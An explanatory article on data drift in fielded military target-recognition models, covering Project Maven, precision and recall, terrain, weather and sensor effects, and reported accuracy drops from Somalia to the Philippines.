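# Data drift in fielded military target-recognition models

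## What a target-recognition model does in the field and what drift means

A target-recognition model is software that picks out objects of military interest, such as tanks, ships or people, in pictures from drones, satellites and other sensors. Engineers make one by showing a neural network many thousands of images in which people have marked the objects, and adjusting the network until its marks agree with theirs. The model works best on pictures that resemble its training images. Its accuracy tends to fall after fielding, when military units get it for real operations, because the pictures change and the model doesn't. The season turns, the enemy brings a new vehicle, or the unit moves to another continent. Engineers call this change in the pictures data drift.

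The best-known American example is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created by memo in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. According to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the department started with video because drones produced far more of it than analysts could watch, and those analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the counts into a spreadsheet. Allen adds that outside experts had advised the department to begin with a problem where lives weren't at stake and an occasional failure wouldn't be a disaster. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed the project, described its aim as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity and then labeling the data", in an interview quoted in *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022). The first algorithms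 reached analysts working against ISIS in early December 2017.

Maven has since spread to satellite and other imagery, and its name is now used for more than one thing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, uses "Maven" for the Pentagon program, which includes the recognition models. The Maven Smart System is a platform built by the data company Palantir. It displays the models' detections beside other intelligence feeds and supports targeting work. All US combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run American operations) now use the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Drift affects the models, so the platform can work perfectly and still display bad detections.

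### One image, from sensor to strike

On a summer evening in 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were going through satellite images at a command post in North Carolina. An AI program had scanned the same images moments earlier, and it proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) excerpts this account from a Bloomberg story. The steps between the scan and the message matter for understanding drift.

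Altitude, view angle, resolution and the crowding of objects all affect how a tank looks in a satellite or drone image. Allen says this variety is why Maven needed such large training sets. By December 2017 people had labeled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The states of the target, sensor and environment that affect an image are usually called operating conditions.

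The detector, a neural network, then processes the pixels and returns a list. Each entry has a rectangular box, a label such as "tank", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the detection is to be correct. The score may not match how often the model is right. For example, only six in ten of the boxes scored 0.9 might be correct. Engineers call the match between scores and accuracy calibration.

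Most boxes on the list are low-scoring and useless, so the software hides every box below a display threshold that someone has to choose. Object detectors generally work this way, but CSIS describes only the yellow boxes that appear on a Maven user's screen, not the scores or thresholds behind them.

An analyst reviews the boxes that remain and confirms or rejects the labels. A confirmed detection can become a target nomination, which is a proposal to strike the detected object. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies the 18th Airborne's exercises and draws on interviews with soldiers and contractors. It lists the remaining steps as locating the object, filtering down to lawful targets, ranking them, assigning them to firing units, and firing. On the platform, a user can compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike from the same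 interface.

People make decisions at several points. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*). His command says that its AI tools generate "points of interest". In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described that phrase as "military speak for everything before a decision to target". People also make less visible decisions earlier in the process, about which algorithms to run and where to set the threshold.

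The analyst's check catches false detections more reliably than missed ones, though. An analyst can reject a yellow box around a rock, but if the model misses a tank, no box appears, and the tank goes unnoticed unless somebody is also watching the raw imagery. Speed makes this worse. Probasco reports that army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour, and that the corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people. If those 20 people shared the decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds, which is too little time to go back over the raw satellite image.

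### Counting tanks and boxes

Suppose ten tanks stand in a valley. The model draws eight boxes labeled "tank". Six are on real tanks, one is on a boulder, and one is on a farm shed.

Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. If there are 10 real objects and the model makes 8 detections, 6 of them correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Low recall means that tanks go undetected, while low precision means that analysts waste time checking false detections, such as sheds, or, worse, mistake them for tanks.

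Raising the score threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Suppose a model draws eight boxes in a scene with ten targets, and six of the boxes are correct. Precision is 75% and recall is 60%. If a higher threshold removes the three lowest-scoring boxes, which contain a boulder, a shed and a real tank in shadow, the five that remain are all correct. Precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. A reported change in "accuracy" may therefore reflect only a change in the threshold.

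Officials and reporters rarely say whether they mean recall or precision when they describe a model's accuracy. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that Maven's first algorithms were correct "about 60 percent of the time", which could mean recall, precision or another measure.

Either calculation also requires someone to know that there were ten tanks. This knowledge of what was really in the scene, established independently of the model, is called ground truth. It's easy to get on a training range, because soldiers parked the tanks there. Over hostile territory it can be very hard to get, and an analyst's agreement with the model is a poor substitute because the analyst started from the model's boxes.

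### What shifts

A little notation helps here. Write x for an image and y for the right label. P(x) describes how often each sort of image turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability that a given label is right for a given image. Multiplied together they describe all the data a model could meet:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution in training and in use. Data drift is distribution shift that appears after the model is fielded. Either factor can change, and there are military examples of both.

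New backgrounds are one source of drift. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes Maven models that did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A person in front of jungle is still a person, so P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not. In principle, a model that had learned what people look like would cope, but a network learns whatever separates the training images. If every person in them stands on yellow dust, much of what it learns may be the contrast with the dust.

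A change in the mix of objects can lower a model's precision even if it handles each vehicle as well as before. Suppose a model finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. On a front with 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it produces 90 correct detections and 5 false ones, for a precision of about 95%. At a port with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it produces 9 correct detections and 50 false ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to about 15%, so most of its tank detections are wrong. P(x) has changed because more of the images show trucks. P(y|x) has also changed for ambiguous images, since a blurry rectangle that was equally likely to be a tank or a truck at the front is almost certainly a truck at the port.

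The correct label for an image can also change, even when the image looks the same. This is concept drift, a change in P(y|x), and the standard military example is a destroyed tank. "Target" is the correct label while the tank can fight. After a missile has burned it out, the hull may look much the same from above, but striking it wastes a munition. The correct label depends on the user's purpose as much as on the image. In the 2020 exercise, the decommissioned tank was the correct target because the soldiers wanted something to practice on.

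Real cases can be hard to classify. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the algorithms performed poorly in Ukraine on snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Snow is a new background. The turretless tanks could be unfamiliar images, if the training set held no wrecks, or concept drift, if it held wrecks labeled "tank" and the users now wanted them left out. Unfamiliar images call for more pictures of wrecks, but concept drift requires relabeling the old pictures, because otherwise their labels would contradict those on any new ones.

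### Two uses of the word "drift"

Some people close to the subject use "drift" in its ordinary sense of slow change. Manson told her radio interviewer about "algorithmic drift", meaning that algorithms tend to become less right over time. That fairly describes what users see, but it can suggest that the software wears out. A model that nobody updates always gives the same output for the same image. Its results get worse because the world stops matching its training images as armies repaint vehicles, add armor or dig in differently.

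Officials and reporters also use "drift" to describe a sudden failure when a unit takes a model that worked in one region and uses it in another. The model has not deteriorated in such cases. It may, for example, always have been this bad at recognizing targets in jungle, but nobody had used it there before.

Most of the public cases of drift are sudden. One is the drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines, which came with a change in what the Pentagon wanted from Maven. The Wire China's introduction to an interview with Manson describes the project's move from desert biomes to the South China Sea. The soldiers in Probasco's account, who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, were also seeing the effect of changed conditions rather than gradual decay. Slow decay may well be common too, but it would be harder to catch than a failure on arrival because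 somebody would have to keep measuring the same model in the same place for months.

Maven's earliest errors, although often discussed alongside drift, came from an extreme distribution shift that was present from the first day. Manson says that developers repurposed models first trained to recognize wedding cakes and bridal veils, and that the resulting models mistook trees for people and, once, a cloud for a school bus. These errors were not drift, because the models had no earlier period of good battlefield performance to decline from.

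### Stale records are a different failure

Old data can also mislead a targeting staff when no vision model has made a mistake. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Those figures are from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published that September. The reporting points to old data rather than a failure of image recognition, although the Maven Smart System was central to the targeting process.

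American records listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed the change and entered a remark in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the entry. The New York Times had already reported in March that Central Command built the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school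 attack* (2026). The old classification went into Maven with the other potential targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

The label that wrongly identified the school as a naval base was years old and stored in a database, and none of these accounts describes a vision model making that mistake from imagery. Retraining a model wouldn't have changed the stored label. Even perfect recall and precision on fresh imagery wouldn't have corrected it unless someone had also connected the model's output to the database. Outdated target data also predates Maven. One former senior intelligence official said that in the mid-2010s some target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

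Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in the platform and expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. The AI also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the work, the company has since added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, which would address stale records but not detector drift.

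Military doctrine already includes an optional human version of that check, called target vetting. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for these strikes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In the same article, Shanahan, Maven's first director, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Almost all of this comes from unnamed officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported, and officials have since described the report as nearly complete for months. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in October, when The Straits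 Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing.

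## How terrain, weather, sensors and targets change a model's accuracy

A detector relies on whatever separated objects from background in its training images. For tanks, that may include the color of the sand, the direction of the shadows or the drones' usual viewing angle, as well as the outline of a turret.

A made-up detector with only two features shows how this goes wrong. For each patch of ground it computes a shape value between 0 and 1 (how tank-like the outline is) and a contrast value (how dark the patch is against its surroundings). In blurry desert images contrast is the cleaner signal, so training settles on these weights:

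score = 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × contrast

The software draws a box around anything that scores above 0.5. A tank on sand, with shape 0.8 and contrast 0.9, scores 0.86. On dark forest soil, the same tank's contrast drops to 0.1 and its score to 0.38, so it gets no box. A puddle on a pale track, with shape 0.2 and contrast 0.9, scores 0.62 and gets one. The missed tank lowers recall and the false detection lowers precision, though neither the tank nor the model's weights have changed. Real networks use far more features, and nobody can list them all, but they fail in much the same way.

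### Recognizing vehicles with the vehicle removed

The clearest open evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from microwave echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. Since the 1990s, the standard public test has been MSTAR, a dataset from the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It contains images of ten military vehicles, and neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of them.

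Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle and the ground near it in every MSTAR image, then trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide border of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Radar specialists had warned about MSTAR's backgrounds since 2004. It is unclear exactly why the ground predicts the vehicle, because the details of the data collection aren't public.

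Another network, given only the central square with the vehicle in it, scored 98.5%. Either the vehicle or the ground is therefore enough for a high score, and the usual test can't show which of them a normally trained network relies on.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply in terrain it wasn't trained on. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large radar dataset from China's National University of Defense Technology. It contains drone images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a woodland, a sandstone area and a patch of bare soil. Using the dataset's official split, Shaya trained a model on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 96.8% on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. A network given only the background scored 75.6% on the training scenes and 6.9% on the new ones. Hiding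 the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so ground that resembled the training scenes had been causing errors.

Still, that gain of 8 points is small compared with the loss of 74. The network given only the vehicle also lost about 64 points from the 94.7% it scored in its training scenes. Leftover ground may have contributed, since Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box is 45. But the vehicle's own radar image probably changes a good deal as well, and removing the background wouldn't fix that.

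### Vegetation, snow, haze and darkness

Liu and colleagues describe how a vehicle's surroundings alter its radar image. Around a factory, buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows that weaken the vehicle's echo. In woodland, the trees add echoes of their own. Radar places objects in an image by their distance from the antenna, so a treetop and a truck parked in front of the tree can appear in the same pixels if they are equally far away, an effect called layover. Seven of the ten models tested classified less than 7% of the woodland images correctly. The other three classified 20% to 28% correctly, and they either used the radar signal's phase or were trained to outline the vehicle as an extra task. Trees cause a simpler problem for cameras because leaves cover the vehicle.

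Terrain also differs between countries, and its effect on accuracy is harder to attribute to one cause. In FMoW-WILDS, a common open test, models sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. In the setup described in *WILDS* (2020), models train on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018, with a separate score for each of five world regions. The test therefore combines a change of time with a change of place. Models generally do worst on Africa, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). A shortage of African training images can't fully explain this, because Oceania had even fewer and models did better there. How closely a region resembles the places that supplied most of the images probably matters too.

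A model's good score for a region can mislead a unit that is moving to one particular country. *OT on the Map* (2026) regroups the same images by country because continents vary so much internally. Accuracy may also drop sharply from one city to another. In *SpaceNet MVOI*, Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019) trained building detectors on satellite images of Atlanta and found that almost none of their performance carried over to other cities.

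Snow removes features outright. It covers roofs and hoods, gives the vehicle and the ground the same color, and in a northern winter it comes with weak light. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, flew a drone over northern Sweden at 120 to 250 meters and labeled 26,313 cars in 8,450 video frames, mostly in snow. YOLOv5s, a widely used detector, found 33.7% of the cars in the test frames with a precision of 54.2%. The newer YOLOv8s found 22.4% with a precision of 65.8%. Training on randomly recolored and rotated copies of the images raised recall to 48.2% and 34.6%. (The study's comparison with other drone datasets seems to have its recall and precision columns the wrong way round, so anyone quoting a recall of 65.8% for snow has probably picked up the precision.)

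The detectors missed most of the cars even though they had trained on the same snowy footage, so these results don't measure drift. Accuracy can drop because new images are harder for any model or because they are only unfamiliar to this one, and the two causes look the same to the user. Training on new images fixes unfamiliarity, but it can't restore a roofline hidden under ten centimeters of snow.

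Haze works by arithmetic. It dims the light from the scene and adds light of its own:

observed brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × haze brightness, with t = e^(−βd)

Haze lets through only a fraction t = e^(−βd) of the light from a target, where d is the distance to the target and β is the density of the haze. It also scatters other light into the camera, but this added light is roughly the same for a tank and the ground beside it, so the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. Suppose the tank is 40 gray levels darker than the ground and β is 0.5 per kilometer. From 2 kilometers away, t is 0.37 and the difference is about 15 levels. From 4 kilometers, the difference is about 5 levels, and camera noise may hide it.

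Researchers often test the effect of weather by adding simulated weather to clear images, so that the original labels stay valid and any loss of accuracy must come from the weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests small-drone detection this way at ten densities of fog. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added cloud and tested 16 models on four satellite and aerial datasets where the task is to name the type of scene. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle of five cloud levels and 15% at the highest. At the highest level, cloud covers the entire image, so a person might not do much better.

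Ordinary cameras take noisier images in the dark because photons arrive at random. A pixel that should collect N photons varies by about √N, so the noise is 1% at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, simulated sensor noise of roughly this kind reduced the models' average accuracy more than cloud did, to 15% at the middle noise level. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. Blur reduced average accuracy less than noise did, to 66%.

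Whitecaps and spray on moving water can cause false detections because they are small and bright, like a small boat in a satellite image. Spray can also hide a hull. A model trained on harbor images from calm days has had few examples of either. This is an inference from how the images form, and the loss of accuracy would depend on the sea state and the camera.

### Viewing angle, resolution and a different sensor

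A vehicle's radar image changes with the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the sensor points. A vehicle 2.5 meters high casts a radar shadow about 9.3 meters long at a depression angle of 15°, 4.3 meters at 30°, 2.5 meters at 45° and 1.4 meters at 60°. A network trained on the vehicle at 15° has therefore learned from images that are mostly shadow. As the angle increases, so does layover, the shift of the roof's echo toward the radar, from 0.7 meters at 15° to 4.3 meters at 60°. The strongest echoes also come from different corners and plates at different angles.

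The usual MSTAR experiment trains a model on radar images of three vehicles taken at a 17° depression angle and tests it at steeper angles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reports average accuracy across published methods of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. Guessing among three vehicles would be right a third of the time, so these figures make the loss look more modest than it is.

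The loss is far larger with 40 types. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR, always using the same number of images. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Networks trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and replacing some of their training images with ones from 15° cut this to 63.9%. More angles might well help if each had plenty of images, but Shaya didn't test that.

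Liu and colleagues changed one condition at a time and ran ten models through each change, which makes it possible to compare the damage.

| What differs between training and test images | Lowest accuracy of the ten models | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random split) | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency (X band to Ku band) | 60.9% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radar wave) | 49.0% | 84.6% |
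| Depression angle (15° to steeper angles) | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 12.9% | 33.6% |

The random split had more training images than the other tests, which explains some of the gap in accuracy but not the order of the results. The polarization and depression-angle tests each used 24,361 training images, yet the best accuracy was 84.6% for polarization and 43.1% for depression angle. A new polarization leaves the vehicle in the same spot with the same surroundings, which is presumably why accuracy was higher on that test. All 40 vehicle types are civilian, so the exact figures may not apply to tanks.

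Satellite images taken at a slant cause similar trouble. They are common in emergencies, when nobody can wait for the satellite to pass overhead. Weir and colleagues used 27 views of Atlanta that one satellite took within five minutes, so season, weather and sunlight stayed constant. They scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. The best model, trained on all the views, scored 0.62 within 25° of vertical, 0.43 between 25° and 40°, and 0.22 at 40° or more.

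When the same model was trained only on the near-vertical views, it scored 0.59 on those and 0.04 on the most oblique ones. Training only on the most oblique views raised the second score to 0.27. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for 0.23 of the 0.55 drop, and the other 0.32 remained even with the right training images. That remainder is probably larger for buildings than it would be for vehicles, because the labels mark where a building meets the ground, and at 54° from vertical the roof of a 10-meter building appears about 14 meters from its base. For a tank 2.5 meters high, the shift is about 3.4 meters. Direction also mattered, since north-facing views were well lit and south-facing views were full of shadow. Models trained only on north-facing views did particularly badly on south-facing ones.

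Images taken at a slant also have lower resolution. In these images a pixel covers 0.46 meters of ground at the best angle and 1.67 meters at the worst. To separate the two effects, Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 meters per pixel and trained again. The average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, so most of the loss came from the angle. Resolution can still matter for vehicles. A tank hull 7 meters long covers about 15 pixels at 0.46 meters per pixel but only about 4 at 1.67, which leaves little shape to recognize. Earlier work that Weir and colleagues cite found small cars easier to detect in sharpened images.

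Replacing the sensor can remove the features a model learned to use. A thermal camera records the heat objects give off, so paint colors disappear and a running engine stands out. A detector trained on daylight video can therefore make little use of what it learned about color and sun shadows. Thermal contrast also changes by the hour, because a parked vehicle warms and cools at a different rate from the ground. Around dawn and dusk the two can reach the same temperature, making the vehicle nearly invisible even to a model trained on thermal images. New satellites cause a milder version of the problem, because they record different color bands and, as *GeoCrossBench* notes, most of the labeled data comes from older satellites.

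### New, camouflaged and damaged targets

A model that sorts vehicles into types can only assign labels from its list. When a vehicle's type isn't on the list, the model either assigns a wrong label or gives every label a low score. If every score is low, the display threshold may hide the vehicle.

Shaya tested a related case, in which the training data includes a vehicle but not from the angle in use. The network was trained on 30 types at both 15° and 60°, and on another 10 types at 15° only. At 60° it identified those 10 types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for networks trained without any 60° images. This is probably because the network had learned to treat the general look of a 60° image as evidence for one of the 30 types, and it gave 89.5% of the 60° images of the other 10 types one of those labels. Its accuracy on the 30 types was reasonably good, at 68.6%, so a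 user would have little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya calls such mistakes confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and not confidence scores.

When an army fields a new vehicle, its enemy may have a few parade photographs of it, taken from the ground, and thousands of overhead images of the older types.

Camouflage deliberately alters the features a model uses to recognize vehicles. Paint brings a vehicle's color closer to the ground's, nets break up its outline, and some nets also hold down heat or scatter radar. The model's scores for vehicles then move closer to its scores for empty ground until the two overlap. Moving the detection threshold can't remove this overlap and only trades missed vehicles for false detections. Terrain stays the same once images of it have been collected, but an enemy who learns what the detector responds to can keep changing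 the nets.

Battle damage unintentionally changes how a vehicle looks. Seen from above, the turret with its long barrel is a tank's most distinctive part, so a tank without its turret lacks the feature a detector is most likely to depend on. Scorching changes the tank's color, and a dead engine shows no heat in infrared. Whether a wreck should count as a target is a separate question. A unit that wants wrecks ignored may welcome the missed detections, but the model may also miss a damaged tank that can still shoot.

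### A new mix of conditions

A new mix of vehicles can lower a model's precision, as with the trucks at the port, and a new mix of conditions can lower its recall. Take a detector that finds 80% of the tanks in desert and 30% of those in snow. Its overall recall is the average of the two, weighted by where the tanks are:

overall recall = (share in desert × 80%) + (share in snow × 30%)

Suppose an acceptance test contains 1,000 tanks, 900 in desert and 100 in snow. The detector finds 720 of the tanks in desert (80%) and 30 of those in snow (30%), so its overall detection rate is 75%. The unit then moves to a front where 900 of every 1,000 tanks are in snow. The detector now finds 80 of the 100 tanks in desert and 270 of the 900 in snow, and its overall rate drops to 35%. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of tanks in snow, since the detection rate in each terrain is unchanged.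 Someone comparing only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

The model was already weak in snow during the test, but the average concealed this. Reporting recall separately for the two conditions would have revealed the weakness, though not very precisely, because a recall of 30% measured on only 100 tanks has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The calculation also assumes that snow is the only thing that changed. If lower cloud at the new front makes the drones fly lower and view the tanks more from the side, recall in snow may no longer be 30%, and an average over conditions from the old test can't predict the new figure.

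### Whether large pretrained models close the gap

One possible remedy is to start from a model trained on a very wide range of images. Large pretrained vision models, also called foundation models, learn general features from huge image collections, and engineers then adapt them to a task with far fewer labels. DINOv3, for example, was trained on over a billion unlabeled images. Those images include many scenes of jungle and snow, so one might expect the model to lose less accuracy when the background changes.

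*Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* compared specialized techniques for adapting a classifier from one world region to another and found them all about equally weak. Ordinary training on top of CLIP, a foundation model that learned from captioned images from the internet, did better.

Pretraining on radar images reduced the accuracy a model lost when the radar frequency changed, but not when the depression angle or scene changed. Liu and colleagues tested SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, beside HiViT, which has the same architecture without the radar pretraining. On the random split, SARATR-X scored 96.4% and HiViT 86.8%. When the radar frequency changed, SARATR-X lost 7 points and HiViT lost 16, so pretraining cut the loss by more than half. SARATR-X lost 57 points and HiViT 55 when the depression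 angle changed, and 77 and 71 when the scene changed. SARATR-X still scored slightly higher than HiViT in the new scenes, 19.5% to 15.8%, but both scores are too low to be of practical use.

Pretraining may even strengthen a model's reliance on background. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X beat an ordinary photograph-trained network by 4 to 6 points when the vehicle was blanked out, although the two were about level on complete images. Learning to fill in missing patches of radar images may make a model very good at recognizing terrain, but Shaya hasn't tested this explanation.

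Training on satellite images has been disappointing so far. According to *DINO Soars* (2026), DINOv3's developers trained one version on satellite imagery, and it did worse on a standard set of satellite tasks, using clean images, than the version trained on ordinary pictures. Under simulated cloud, noise and blur, Lehmann and colleagues found that models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery held up no better than models pretrained on everyday photographs, and were more overconfident. On the two datasets where every model received the same color bands, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at the middle cloud level was 0.44 for the satellite-trained models and 0.25 for the others. On clear images, the two groups' gaps were nearly equal.

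Lehmann and colleagues have a tentative explanation. When cloud covered an image, the satellite-trained models' internal representation of it changed less than the photograph-trained models' did. Their accuracy fell just as far, however, so it was mainly their confidence that stayed steady. On badly altered images, about 14% of the satellite-trained models' answers were wrong with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the photograph-trained models. An analyst who sorts detections by confidence would see those mistakes near the top. Benchmarks that record only accuracy, such as *REOBench* (2025) with its twelve kinds of image corruption, can't measure this overconfidence.

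These experiments are limited because Lehmann and colleagues froze the pretrained models and trained only a small final layer, used synthetic corruptions, and tested the models on naming scenes, which is easier to do from background than finding a tank. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested real changes of place, time, scale and sensor, and retrained the models in full. Each of the top three models came first in one or two kinds of change and lost to another model in the rest, so a model that did well on a change of region could still be the wrong choice for a change of sensor.

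## The accuracy drops reported from Project Maven and other fielded systems

Laboratory studies of these drops come with image counts and published test sets, but the figures from the field are a few round percentages, most of which trace back to Katrina Manson. She reported the best-known comparison of soldiers and software for Bloomberg in February 2024, published her book on Maven in 2026, and then retold parts of it in at least six interviews. Reviewers retold other parts, so the same 30% figure in a review and two interviews should be counted as a single report.

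Outsiders can check very little of what has been reported about Maven's accuracy. The project has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests since soon after Google's involvement caused an uproar in 2018, and its budget is classified, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Kraus admires Manson's book about the project but says she may sometimes have received a curated view. Manson conducted more than 200 interviews for the book, according to its publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *Project Maven*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, talked to her every Friday for a year. She says he never shared operational details, so the accuracy figures presumably came from other people, whom she doesn't name in the interviews she gave.

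The drops probably happened, since insiders have little reason to invent a failure of their own project. The size of the drops is less certain, because a larger drop makes the team's later fix look more impressive.

### Somalia and the first algorithms

Maven's team sent early algorithms to a site at Baledogle, Somalia, at the end of 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team picked Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because someone on the project knew a commander there.

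Manson said in an NPR interview carried by Texas Public Radio that the early models misidentified rocks as buildings, as well as trees as people and a cloud as a school bus. She didn't say how common such errors were or tie them to one country. Kraus comes closest to giving a rate for Somalia, writing that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, even after a contractor had helped the operators get some use out of the software. That precision of below 50% is one of the few Maven figures with a clear denominator, the number of boxes on the screen.

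The first combat trials, in December 2017, produced a much higher accuracy figure. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports about 80% accuracy a week after the trials began in recognizing people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones. The article places this first deployment in the Middle East, so these may not be the Somali results. Government Executive's figure of 60% dates from the same month.

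The 80% figure and the "more than half wrong" claim could both be true of the same model. Suppose a scene holds 100 people and vehicles, and the model finds 80 of them but also draws 90 boxes on bushes and rocks. Its recall is 80%, but 90 of its 170 boxes, or 53%, are wrong. An official who wanted to show progress could quote the recall, while an annoyed operator could quote the share of wrong boxes.

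A model's measured recall on video also depends on whether detections are counted by frame or by person. The Somali software judged each frame separately, so a box would appear on a man in one frame and vanish in the next. Analysts found the flicker so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. A model that finds a man in 40% of frames has a recall of 40% by frame, but its recall by person may be close to 100%, because at least one frame in a few seconds of video will probably have a box on him. None of the published figures includes the unit of counting.

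The same period produced Maven's first successes. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a man hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Another time, according to Manson's radio interview, the software quickly spotted a farmer crossing a field that US forces were about to strike, while the people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him. These cases show that the software could help, but they are consistent with a precision below 50%, since Manson also says that the algorithms were "picking up everything", and a model that marks nearly everything will also mark the hidden man.

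Developers could also change the apparent accuracy by changing the list of labels. In an early case Manson described in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Microsoft found subclasses too hard to distinguish and cut its labels to two, people and vehicles. Details as small as three pixels can separate one subclass from another. Experienced drone screeners can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms couldn't.

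With fewer labels, a model has fewer ways to be wrong. If it finds 90 of 100 people but correctly sorts only 50 of them into men, women and children, it scores 50% on the detailed labels and 90% on "person". A model that only labels people is less useful despite its higher score, because the project had wanted to tell men, women and children apart, and the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish who may be a target. Manson warned that this early case doesn't represent today's algorithms, but she told Hendrix that the technology stayed "extremely shonky for years" after the Somali breakthrough, and by the end of 2018 Maven had spread to more than 60 sites.

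### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

The clearest reported case of a model failing after a move to a new location is in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China in June 2026 that algorithms which had become good enough in desert conditions "completely collapsed to 30 percent accuracy or lower" there. She attributed the drop to different objects and a largely green background. For comparison, *Point, click, destroy* reports a 70% success rate in Afghanistan.

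Neither account gives the date of the drop or the number of images scored. The drop must have come before the Ukraine war, because Manson says that models trained "in the desert or in the Philippines" then failed in Ukraine. In the same answer she says that the models "couldn't recognize anything", which is much worse than 30%, so the 30% figure is best read as rough.

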